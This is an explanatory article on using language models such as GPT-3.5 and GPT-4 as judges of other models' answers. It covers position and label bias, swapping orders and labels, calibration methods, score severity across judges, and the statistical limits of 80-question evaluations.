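# GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as graders of language-model answers: position bias, source labels and the practice of swapping labels

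## How GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are used to grade answers

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are large language models from OpenAI that researchers have used since 2023 to grade other models' answers. The researcher puts a question and one or two answers into a prompt, the model writes an assessment, and a short script extracts a score or a winner from it. A model used this way is called a judge, and the practice is called LLM-as-a-judge. Developers use the verdicts to rank chatbots. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), describes how developers also use the verdicts in training.

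A model that judges the same two answers a second time may pick the other one because their order, their labels or their stated authors have changed.

### Why use a model as the judge

A program can score a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, but that method doesn't work for open-ended requests. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a test set of 80 questions, one of which asks for a lively travel post about Hawaii. The older automatic measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words that an output shares with a reference text. Two good posts about Hawaii may share very few words, so a low count is weak evidence that a post is bad.

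Programs can also fail to grade questions that have a definite answer. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) tested how models handle probabilities. Many responses implied the answer without stating it in a fixed form, which made pattern matching unreliable. The researchers instead gave the responses and the expected answers to Meta's Llama 3.3-70B to grade, and its decisions matched human decisions on 99 of 100 sampled responses.

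Fixed-answer tests miss much of what users care about. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B, which has no chat training, with Vicuna-13B, the same model after training on conversations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 and Vicuna-13B scored 52.1. On the open-ended questions of MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave them 2.61 and 6.39 out of 10.

People can grade open answers, but they are slow. Zheng and colleagues needed 58 people, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on six models. For comparison, Alexander (2026) paid 54 cents to have GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, mark 56 student projects, and $26.77 to have Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 do the same job (*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*).

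The practice of grading answers with GPT-4 spread from LMSYS's blog post *Vicuna* (30 March 2023), which announced a chatbot of that name. To evaluate it, the team wrote 80 questions with GPT-4's help and collected answers from Vicuna and four other chatbots. They then put Vicuna's answer and another chatbot's into one prompt and had GPT-4 score both out of 10. Over all the questions, Vicuna got 638 points and ChatGPT 693. Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's, which the post's title gave as "90%* ChatGPT Quality". The asterisk led to a note describing the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific", and LMSYS also said that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code or mathematics. The MT-Bench study, which members of the team published later that year, listed ten other works, concurrent or later, that had tried the same approach. It also reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often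 as the experts agreed with one another.

### The grading formats

In pairwise comparison the judge sees two answers to one question and names the better one or a tie. Shortened and paraphrased, the prompt of Zheng and colleagues runs:

> Below are a user's question and answers from Assistant A and Assistant B. Decide impartially which answer serves the user better, considering factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. Explain your comparison before giving your verdict. Ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. End with A if Assistant A's answer is better, B if Assistant B's is better, or C for a tie.

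The original prompt includes an instruction to ignore the order of the answers and the names of the assistants. Every judge that Zheng and colleagues tried with this prompt still showed position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt.

Pairwise comparison also gets expensive as the number of models grows. Six models make 15 pairs per question, and 30 judgments if the researcher runs each pair in both orders. Single-answer grading needs only six, because the judge sees one answer and gives it a score:

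> Here are a user's question and an assistant's answer. Assess the answer on the same qualities. Explain briefly, then give a rating from 1 to 10.

Grading against a reference answer adds a correct solution to either of these prompts. In the pairwise case:

> Here are a question, a correct solution, and the answers of Assistant A and Assistant B. Check both answers against the solution, correct any mistakes, then say which answer is better or whether they tie.

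An arithmetic problem from Zheng and colleagues shows why a judge might need a reference answer. A shopper buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4, as judge, correctly wrote the sum as $100 + $90 + $90, but gave the total as $295 and declared the second assistant right. Given the question alone, it answered $280, which is correct. The wrong answers in the prompt had apparently misled it. On ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 graded a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut that to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate call, then adding that solution to the prompt as a reference, cut it to 3.

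Li and colleagues classify judging prompts by how many answers the grader receives (one, two or a longer list) and what it produces (scores, a ranking or a selection). The two choices are independent. In the Vicuna evaluation, for example, the grader received two answers and scored each one. The scores depended on which answers were paired. Vicuna's 80 answers totalled 704 points when paired with Alpaca's and 638 when paired with ChatGPT's, so the totals are not grades on a fixed scale.

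### Reading off the verdict

Zheng and colleagues had the judge model explain its reasoning and then print the letter of its verdict in double square brackets, so that a script could extract it. If the model breaks this format, the script may find nothing. In their test of position bias with the standard prompt, this format error occurred in 2.5% of cases for GPT-3.5 and in none for GPT-4.

Behind the printed letter lies a probability for every token that the model could have written at that point. The model computes a number $z_i$ for each candidate token $i$ and turns these numbers into probabilities:

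$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the researcher sets. If a judge writes its verdict straight away and, at temperature 1, gives the first answer a 55% chance of winning and the second 45%, the first answer will win about 55% of many runs. At temperature 2, it will win about 52.5%. At temperature 0, the model by convention always writes the most probable token, so the first answer wins every run. Researchers like this setting because it makes the verdict repeatable, but if the two answers are equally good, it also lets a slight bias towards the first position decide every verdict.

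A researcher with access to the probabilities can skip the draw. For a judge that replies YES or NO, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses

$$P(\text{YES}) = \frac{q(\text{YES})}{q(\text{YES}) + q(\text{NO})}$$

where each $q$ adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that spell that verdict. At temperature 0 a printed YES looks the same whether this number was 51% or 99%. With ratings, the equivalent is a weighted mean. If the judge puts 50% on a 7, 30% on an 8 and 20% on a 9, the most probable rating is 7 and the mean is 7.7. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared these two readings in 120 cases, and the mean did better in 92 of them.

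All this assumes that the verdict is not already determined before the judge writes it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the judge had to fill in a reasoning field before its verdict field, and the reasoning had already determined the verdict. The verdict token only repeated that result, so its probability did not indicate how close the decision had been.

A judge asked to give its verdict first may not do so. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that three judges from the open Qwen3 family opened with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs. A script can still compare the probabilities of the answer letters at that point, but it will mostly pick whichever answer came first. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the answers trade places, so a judge that always picked the first answer would flip on every pair. (How a study counts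 ties affects this figure.) On the pairs without an opening verdict, the script's verdict flipped on 89.7%, against 47.5% when the researchers let the judge finish writing. Accuracy moved by less than a point in seven of ten conditions, so checking accuracy alone can miss the problem. Some of the position bias in a published figure may therefore come from the script and not from the judge.

### Position, neutral label and source label

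Suppose two models are asked how to keep a basil plant alive indoors. The shorter answer recommends a sunny window and watering whenever the soil feels dry. The longer one gives the same advice and adds a paragraph on pruning.

Each answer appears either first or second in the prompt. It usually also has a neutral label, such as "Assistant A", that reveals nothing about who wrote it. It may instead have a source label, such as "GPT-4", "a human" or "your own answer", that states or implies who wrote it. A researcher can change the position or the label without changing the text of the answer.

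| Prompt | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | short answer, "Assistant A" | long answer, "Assistant B" |
| Position swap | long answer, "Assistant A" | short answer, "Assistant B" |
| Label swap | short answer, "Assistant B" | long answer, "Assistant A" |
| Source labels | short answer, "GPT-4" | long answer, "a human" |

If a judge picks the short answer in the starting prompt and the long one after the position swap, it has picked the first answer both times. It has also picked "Assistant A" both times, because the neutral labels stay with the places in a position swap, so these results don't show whether it is following the place or the label. The label swap tests this by returning the short answer to first place but giving the long one the label "Assistant A". If the judge then picks the long answer, it is following the label, which is label bias, and if it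 picks the short answer, it is following the place, which is position bias.

The last row of the table tests for a source-label effect, which is any change in the verdict caused by the stated author when the text stays the same. This differs from self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing beyond what the quality warrants, which can occur even when the prompt contains no source label.

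The text being graded can still contain source labels after they are removed from the prompt. Alexander gave credit for stating which AI tools were used in a project, and in 44% of the final submissions the model that wrote it identified itself as another developer's model. Nearly all of these were models from Google, DeepSeek and Z.AI that named Anthropic as their maker.

### The severity of the scale

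When the prompt contains only one answer, there is no order to swap, but one judge may give a 6 to an answer that another would give an 8. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes, and Alexander's experiment of November 2026 gives an idea of how far they can shift. Seven current models marked 56 undergraduate data-science projects, which human teaching assistants had also marked, on 22 rubric items worth 100 points in total.

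| Judge | Average difference from the teaching assistants, in points | Correlation with their marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects only) | −6.3 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 0.71 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 0.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |

A project that a teaching assistant scored at 80 would get about 74 from one judge and 32 from another. The size of GPT-6 Sol's average error is 48.1 whether or not sign is counted, so it must have scored nearly every project lower than the teaching assistant did.

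How harshly a judge marks is separate from how well its marks track the humans'. Claude Opus 5.5 is among the harshest judges in the table, yet its marks track the humans' best. Claude Haiku 4.5 tracks them worst, even though its average mark is the closest to theirs. In a separate test, Alexander planted faults in copies of one finished project. Haiku 4.5 gave full marks to every copy, including one whose data came from a random number generator but was attributed in the text to the US Geological Survey, which the other six judges gave zero.

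The teaching assistants were not necessarily right. They were grading learners and may well have been generous, and the models used a slightly different rubric. Model judges are also not always harsher than people. In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 grade open answers to course questions from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, on a four-step scale from incorrect to correct. On a sample that humans also graded, GPT-4's grades were about 2.75% higher on average than the humans'.

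If one judge scores both answers, a constant severity doesn't affect the difference between their scores. It does matter when scores are measured against a fixed pass mark or compared across studies that used different judges. Scores also vary randomly. Alexander found that when the same judge marked the same submission three times, the scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average, so a 3-point gap between two single gradings is weak evidence of a real difference.

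### Dated versions, and the judges of 2026

The names "GPT-4" and "GPT-3.5" each cover several versions, which OpenAI identifies by date. Zheng and colleagues made their worked examples with gpt-4-0314, the version of 14 March 2023, and warned that later versions might not reproduce them. The GPT-3.5 counterpart was gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. When a study gives only the plain name, it is harder to tell which version it used. In June 2023, OpenAI announced in *function calling and other api updates* that "gpt-4" and "gpt-3.5-turbo" would switch to newer versions on 27 June. An experiment that used one of these names both before and after the switch therefore used two different versions as graders.

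None of these versions is still generally available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates of 13 September 2024 for gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and 26 March 2026 for gpt-4-0314. OpenAI scheduled their successors, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Batista (2026) confirmed in *Fim de uma era*, a report in the Brazilian trade press, that the October shutdown had gone ahead, and named gpt-4-0613 as one of the models affected. By mid-November OpenAI no longer listed either model among those due to be shut down. The remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions are due to be shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but ordinary researchers can't rerun the 2023 experiments with the original judge models.

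The seven models in Alexander's comparison are a fair sample of what researchers now use instead of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Alexander left out the strongest models, Anthropic's Fable, OpenAI's Astra and Google's Argon, because of the cost. Villuri and colleagues used small open-weight judges, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. A researcher can run these locally, see every token probability, and keep using them for as long as the files last.

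## Vicuna against ChatGPT: a winner that changes with the order

In the Vicuna evaluation, GPT-4 scored two answers given in the same prompt. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, ran the same kind of evaluation with the answers in both orders and found that the order could decide which chatbot won.

Wang and colleagues used LMSYS's 80 questions, with answers by Vicuna-13B, ChatGPT and Alpaca-13B, a weaker chatbot built on the same base model as Vicuna. GPT-4 and ChatGPT judged the answers. "ChatGPT" here means GPT-3.5, and their released code specifies the version gpt-3.5-turbo-0301.

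In its prompt, LMSYS labelled the answers "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2" and asked the judge to give each a score from 1 to 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The judge had to print both scores before explaining them. LMSYS also asked it not to let the order of the answers affect its judgment.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's win rate in first place | Vicuna's win rate in second place | Verdicts that changed |
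|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 (46.3%) |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 (5.0%) |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 (82.5%) |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 (52.5%) |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 2 of 80 questions when Vicuna's answers came first and on 66 when they came second. Someone who wanted to advertise Vicuna could have reported the 66 wins by putting its answers second. ChatGPT was judging its own answers, but a preference for its own writing can't explain the reversal, because the answers were the same in both orders.

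Wang and colleagues call the flip rate the conflict rate. A verdict can be a win, a tie or a loss for Vicuna, so a win that becomes a tie also counts as a conflict. Verdicts can change even when the total number of wins stays the same. GPT-4 gave Vicuna 74 wins over Alpaca in both orders, but four verdicts changed between them.

GPT-4 favoured the first answer and ChatGPT the second, but these preferences depended on the prompt. Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for the better answer without scores. With this prompt, ChatGPT favoured the first answer, giving Vicuna a win rate of 67.5% when its answer came first and 45.8% when it came second. GPT-4 favoured the first answer even more strongly than before, with Vicuna's win rate against ChatGPT falling from 46.3% when its answer came first to 2.5% when it came second. Wang and colleagues did not investigate the cause of the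 bias or try swapping the labels, so some of it may be label bias.

*QLoRA* (2023) independently found an order effect on the same 80 questions. GPT-4 scored a new chatbot, Guanaco-65B, at 96.7% of ChatGPT's total when ChatGPT's answers came first and at 101.9% when Guanaco's did. Nearly every system scored better when its answers came first. The exception was GPT-4, which scored 110.1% of ChatGPT's total when its answers came first and 119.4% when they came second.

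Current judges still have this problem. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four of them, when not allowed to declare a tie, changed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs after the order was swapped.

### Close pairs change more often

When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4 changed 46.3% of its verdicts on Vicuna against ChatGPT but only 5% on Vicuna against Alpaca. Wang and colleagues suggest that Alpaca's answers were so much worse that the position bias couldn't make up the difference. If a judge gives the first answer one extra point, an answer that is better by half a point will lose when it comes second, but one that is better by three points will win in either position.

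To check this, they grouped GPT-4's verdicts by the difference between the two scores. The order often changed the verdict when the scores were at most one point apart, but seldom when they were three or more apart. This check is rough because position also affects the scores themselves.

In LMSYS's original evaluation, ChatGPT led Vicuna by an average of about 0.7 points per question, which is well within the range where the order of the answers can change the verdict. Researchers often want a judge to compare two good models that are this close in quality. But a large difference in quality doesn't always prevent the problem. As a judge, ChatGPT changed more than half of its verdicts when the order was swapped, even when comparing Vicuna with Alpaca.

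### Explanation before score

A GPT model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on what came before it. If the judge writes its scores first, the explanation can't affect them. Wang and colleagues therefore had the judge write its explanation before the scores. They repeated this several times at temperature 1 and averaged the scores. They call this method multiple evidence calibration, and write $k$ for the number of explanations.

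This reduced the order effect even before Wang and colleagues added a position swap. In the 2024 version of their study, ChatGPT's conflict rate fell from 82.5% to 35.0% with the scoring prompt, but only from 50.0% to 42.5% with the prompt that asked directly for the better answer. The 82.5% figure therefore depends heavily on having ChatGPT give a single pair of scores before any reasoning.

With ChatGPT as the judge, agreement with human votes was worse at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.4 than at 0.6 or 1.0. Wang and colleagues think that a low temperature leaves too little variety for averaging to help, while a high one makes the judgments worse.

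Later evidence on explanations is mixed. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested GPT-4o and three smaller judges with and without an explanation before the verdict. When the judges gave scores and the researchers took the mean of the score distribution, accuracy was higher without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. When the judges picked a winner directly, the explanation usually helped. The researchers think that writing an explanation commits the judge to one line of reasoning and hides how uncertain it was. Sampling several explanations, as Wang and colleagues did, may recover some of that uncertainty.

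### Averaging over both orders

Balanced position calibration adds a position swap. The judge scores the pair $k$ times in the original order and $k$ times in the reverse order, and each answer's final score is the average of its $2k$ scores. If $S_R^i$ is the $i$-th score of answer $R$ in first place and $S_R'^i$ its $i$-th score in second place, the final score is

$$CS_R = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(S_R^i + S_R'^i\right)$$

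The answer with the higher final score wins. Here is an example with invented scores for the two answers about the basil plant, with $k = 3$:

| Order | Short answer's scores | Long answer's scores | Verdicts for the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer first | 8, 9, 8 | 7, 8, 8 | win, win, tie |
| Long answer first | 7, 8, 7 | 9, 9, 9 | loss, loss, loss |
| Average of all six | 7.83 | 8.33 | |

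The short answer wins by an average of 8.33 to 7.67 when it comes first, but loses by 7.33 to 9 when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, the long answer wins by half a point. That result is fair if coming first adds about the same number of points to either answer. A stricter rule that counts a win only when both orders agree would make this pair a tie.

Averaging before choosing a winner uses information that the stricter rule discards. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared the two approaches with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, using probabilities instead of scores. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, accuracy was 56.7% when a verdict was picked in each order and the two were then combined, and 73.1% when the probabilities were combined first. The strength of each preference helped to identify the better answer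 even when the two orders disagreed.

### Sending the most divided pairs to people

The six verdicts in the invented example are two wins, a tie and three losses. Wang and colleagues measure how divided such a set is by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the $2k$ verdicts that equal $v$, where $v$ is a win, tie or loss, and a verdict that never occurs adds 0 to the sum. With natural logarithms, the example's entropy is about 1.01, close to the maximum of 1.10 for an even three-way split. Six identical verdicts would give 0.

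In human-in-the-loop calibration, people judge the pairs with the highest entropy, and their majority verdict replaces the model's. Wang and colleagues did this for 16 of the 80 pairs, a fifth of the total. The entropy is calculated from verdicts in both orders, so a model that always picks the first answer gets a high entropy, whereas it would look perfectly consistent with six samples in one order. Picking pairs by the two-order entropy gave better final accuracy than picking them by entropy from one order or at random.

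The method can't find pairs on which the judge is consistently wrong, since these have an entropy of 0.

### Accuracy against human votes

To test the three remedies, three of the study's authors independently judged Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to all 80 questions. They saw each pair in random order, spent about three minutes on it and chose a win, a tie or a loss. Their majority vote counted as the correct verdict.

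Accuracy below is the share of pairs on which a judge matched that majority. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Costs are in dollars for all 80 pairs.

| Method | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 kappa | GPT-4 cost | ChatGPT accuracy | ChatGPT kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first, then explanation | 52.7% | 0.24 | 2.00 | 44.4% | 0.06 |
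| One explanation, then scores | 56.5% | 0.29 | 2.00 | 52.6% | 0.23 |
| Three explanations, one order | 58.7% | 0.30 | 3.19 | 53.2% | 0.24 |
| Six explanations, one order | 60.9% | 0.33 | 4.98 | 55.6% | 0.27 |
| Three explanations in each order | 62.5% | 0.37 | 6.38 | 58.8% | 0.31 |
| The same, with people judging 16 pairs | 73.8% | 0.56 | 23.10 | 71.3% | 0.52 |

The individual annotators matched the majority on 68.8%, 76.3% and 70.0% of pairs, an average of 71.7%. Wang and colleagues put the cost of one annotator at 30 dollars, so GPT-4 with human help appears to match the majority more often than the average annotator does, and for less money.

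But the majority vote supplied the verdicts on the 16 pairs and was also the standard for accuracy, so those verdicts were automatically correct. Replacing GPT-4's verdicts on 16 random pairs would still have raised its accuracy to about 70%. Selecting pairs by entropy score did better because it picked out pairs on which the judge was likely to be wrong. The accuracy figures imply that GPT-4 had been wrong on 9 of its 16 selected pairs, compared with 30 of all 80, and ChatGPT on 10 of its 16, compared with 33 of all 80. GPT-4's other 21 errors remained because its verdicts on those pairs were not divided enough for the pairs to be selected.

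### What the swap adds

The full method without human help raised GPT-4's accuracy by 9.8 points and ChatGPT's by 14.3. Most of the gain came from writing the explanation first and taking more samples. Comparing six explanations in one order with three in each order isolates the effect of the swap, because both use six samples. The swap raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60.9% to 62.5% and ChatGPT's from 55.6% to 58.8%. That is about one more pair judged correctly for GPT-4 and two or three more for ChatGPT.

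The swap also costs more for the same number of samples. With GPT-4, it costs $6.38, compared with $4.98 for a single order. OpenAI charges for both the text a model reads and the text it writes. Six explanations from one prompt incur the reading charge once, but the swap uses two prompts and incurs it twice. For the price of the swap, GPT-4 could have written about two more explanations in one order.

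These small gains understate the value of swapping, which matters more for preventing the order from consistently favouring one model. Wang and colleagues calculated the one-order figures by randomising the order of each pair and averaging the accuracy over 100 runs. With a random order, first place helps Vicuna on some questions and ChatGPT on others, so the bias acts mostly as noise. If a researcher always puts Vicuna first, the bias helps Vicuna on every question, and its win rate with GPT-4 as the judge is 51.3%, compared with 23.8% when it is always second.

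Results from current judges support this reading. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) ran eighteen judges on 1,850 pairs in both orders and compared their accuracy from one order with their accuracy from the average of both. It concluded that averaging is "a robustness step rather than a source of accuracy". Averaging needs a readable verdict from both orders, so it can reduce accuracy if the judge breaks the required format. Qwen3.6 lost 67 pairs that it had judged correctly in the original order because its output for the swapped order was invalid.

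### How much 80 questions can show

A gain of one to three pairs is too small to distinguish from luck. If the 80 questions are a random sample of the questions one might ask, an accuracy of $\hat p$ on $N$ questions has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

GPT-4's 62.5% has a standard error of 5.4 points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 52% to 73%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such intervals are too narrow below a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 51.5% to 72.3%. Both intervals include the 60.9% that GPT-4 reached without the swap and the human average of 71.7%.

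Comparing two separate intervals can miss real differences, because it ignores the fact that both methods judged the same 80 pairs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that question-by-question comparisons can detect differences several times smaller in controlled experiments. Even with such a comparison, the gain from the swap is too small to be significant. If every verdict whose correctness changed went from wrong to right, a two-sided test at the usual 5% level would need at least six such verdicts, or 7.5 points, to rule out chance. If some went from right to wrong, the net gain would have to be larger still. The swap helped both judges, which is mildly encouraging, but they shared the same questions and the same human votes.

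Other researchers have reused these votes to compare methods whose results are just as close. In *ChatEval*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) had two copies of a model, each assigned a different role, discuss the answers before giving a verdict. With GPT-4, this method matched the votes on 51 of 80 pairs (63.8%), compared with 49 (61.3%) for a single judge and 50 (62.5%) for the method of Wang and colleagues.

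The human votes are also an unreliable standard. Each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority, so the 71.7% is higher than an outsider with the same judgment could expect to score. This makes the models look worse than they should in comparison with people.

The three annotators matched the majority on 55, 61 and 56 of the 80 pairs, or 172 times in total, which gives a rough idea of how often they agreed with one another. A unanimous pair contributes three matches, a two-to-one pair two and a three-way split one. If all 80 pairs had been two-to-one, there would have been 160 matches, so there must have been 12 more unanimous pairs than three-way splits. Depending on the number of three-way splits, two annotators agreed on between 43% and 58% of pairs on average.

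*QLoRA* also reported only moderate agreement among people on these questions, with a kappa of 0.42, and its own authors disagreed about many answers by ChatGPT and Guanaco-65B. People can agree much more when the task has a clearer criterion. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), pairs of experts chose which of two outputs followed an instruction better and agreed on 94% of 80 sampled items.

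## The MT-Bench study: swapping the answers and renaming the assistants

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare answers from different chatbots, so one answer could be clearly better than the other. Zheng and colleagues instead tested position bias on pairs of similar answers. To produce each pair, they gave GPT-3.5 the first question of one of the 80 MT-Bench conversations twice, at temperature 0.7. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, then judged every pair in both orders.

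This is a hard test, because even people sometimes couldn't tell the two answers apart. But a judge could pass it by declaring a tie both times. The judges were capable of that, since they always declared a tie when two answers were word for word the same.

### Position or name

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the judges were responding to an answer's position or to the assistant's name by running both their default prompt and a "rename" version, which replaced "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with other names.

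| Judge | Prompt | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Consistent in both orders | Unreadable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | default | 30.0% | 5.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | rename | 28.7% | 5.0% | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | default | 50.0% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | rename | 38.8% | 6.2% | 51.2% | 3.8% |
| Claude-v1 | default | 75.0% | 0.0% | 23.8% | 1.2% |
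| Claude-v1 | rename | 11.2% | 28.7% | 56.2% | 3.8% |

With the default prompt, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 28 of the 80 pairs (35%) when the answers were swapped. It favoured the first answer on 24 of those pairs and the second on 4. Random wavering can't explain that split, because it would favour each position about equally often. The split was 40 to 1 for GPT-3.5 and 60 to 0 for Claude-v1.

The shares in each row add up to about 100%, so the table must include any pairs with a tie in one order and a winner in the other, but Zheng and colleagues don't say in which column. Wang and colleagues counted every such pair as a flip, so it's risky to compare GPT-4's 35% with the 46.3% they found.

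Renaming the assistants made GPT-4 consistent on one more pair, so the names had little to do with its bias. GPT-3.5 became consistent on four more pairs and still mostly favoured the first answer. Claude-v1, by contrast, went from 19 consistent pairs to 45, and when its verdict still depended on the order, it now tended to favour the second answer. Zheng and colleagues conclude that Claude-v1 had a bias towards the name "Assistant A", which in the default prompt always belongs to the first answer.

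The position bias of Vicuna-13B, tested as a cheap judge, reversed in the same way. The model favoured the first answer on 53.8% of pairs under the default names and on 12.5% under the new ones, while its share for the second answer rose from 8.8% to 40.0%. Its consistency hardly moved, from 15.0% to 16.2%, so consistency alone would not have shown that the names had an effect.

The rename test can show that names affect the grading, but it can't fully separate their effect from that of position. Each new name still belonged to one position, so Claude-v1's preference for the second answer after the renaming could come from position bias or from a bias toward the second name. Zheng and colleagues don't say what the new names were.

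### What the instructions achieve

Zheng and colleagues also tried a short prompt without the instructions to ignore the order of the answers and to explain the comparison first. GPT-4's consistency fell from 65.0% to 62.5%, GPT-3.5's from 46.2% to 38.8% and Claude-v1's from 23.8% to 22.5%. With both instructions, the judges were consistent on only two, six and one more of the 80 pairs, respectively.

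GPT-4's explanations don't reveal the bias either. In one example, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B. One covered dress code and learning a few Japanese phrases, and the other covered addressing people by their titles and avoiding direct eye contact. GPT-4 judged the pair in both orders. Each time it picked the first answer, called it more detailed and listed topics the other had left out. Both lists were broadly accurate, so someone who saw only one order would have had no reason to doubt the verdict.

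### Open questions and evenly matched models

The order mattered much more in some subjects than in others:

| Subject | Consistent | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 36% | 60% | 4% |
| Writing | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Science and engineering | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| Roleplay | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| Reasoning | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| Extraction | 78% | 12% | 10% |
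| Coding | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Mathematics | 86% | 4% | 10% |

The percentages are all even, which suggests 50 pairs per subject. If so, humanities and writing differ by only three pairs, which means little, but humanities and mathematics differ by 25. A mathematical answer is often simply right or wrong, while two essays on economic policy can each be better in some respect, so their order can more easily affect the grader's choice.

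Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge three pairs of different models with the default prompt. It was consistent on 67.5% of questions for the pair closest in performance and on 98.8%, or 79 of 80, for the pair furthest apart. The 67.5% is barely higher than the 65.0% from the main test, which compared two answers from the same model, so a researcher comparing two chatbots of similar strength should expect about as much inconsistency.

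### Adding examples to the prompt

Zheng and colleagues next added three worked examples to the prompt, a technique called few-shot prompting. Answer A was better in one example, answer B was better in another, and the third was a tie. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna wrote the answers in these examples, and GPT-4 wrote the judgments.

| Judge | Consistent, without and with examples | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
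|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% → 77.5% | 30.0% → 10.0% | 5.0% → 12.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% → 55.0% | 50.0% → 16.2% | 1.2% → 28.7% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% → 63.7% | 75.0% → 21.2% | 0.0% → 11.2% |

GPT-4 no longer clearly favored either position, although the order still changed its verdict on 18 pairs. GPT-3.5 became more consistent, but its bias shifted from the first answer to the second.

The examples made the prompts longer, which quadrupled the cost, but GPT-4's agreement with human votes stayed about the same. Zheng and colleagues also worried that the examples might introduce new biases, so they left them out of their main experiments.

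Training can also make a judge more consistent. The team ran Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. After training on 20,000 of these votes, Vicuna-13B was consistent on 65.0% of pairs, the same as GPT-4 without examples.

### Why ChatGPT favoured the second answer in the other study

GPT-3.5 preferred the first answer in the MT-Bench study, but Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT, which is also GPT-3.5, strongly favoured the second.

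The two studies almost certainly used the same version of the model. Wang and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. Zheng and colleagues give only the plain name, but they published in early June 2023, before OpenAI moved that name to a newer version. The tests differed in several other ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Vicuna against ChatGPT | two answers from GPT-3.5 |
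| Names | Assistant 1, Assistant 2 | Assistant A, Assistant B |
| Place of the instructions | after the answers | before the answers |
| Verdict | a score for each answer | A, B or a tie |
| Explanation | after the scores | before the verdict |
| Position favoured | second | first |

The prompt alone makes a large difference. On the same Vicuna and ChatGPT texts, ChatGPT changed far fewer verdicts when Wang and colleagues asked for a winner instead of scores. But asking for scores isn't enough to reverse the preference for the first answer. When Zheng and colleagues changed their own prompt to ask for two scores, GPT-3.5 still favoured the first on 33.8% of pairs and the second on 11.2%.

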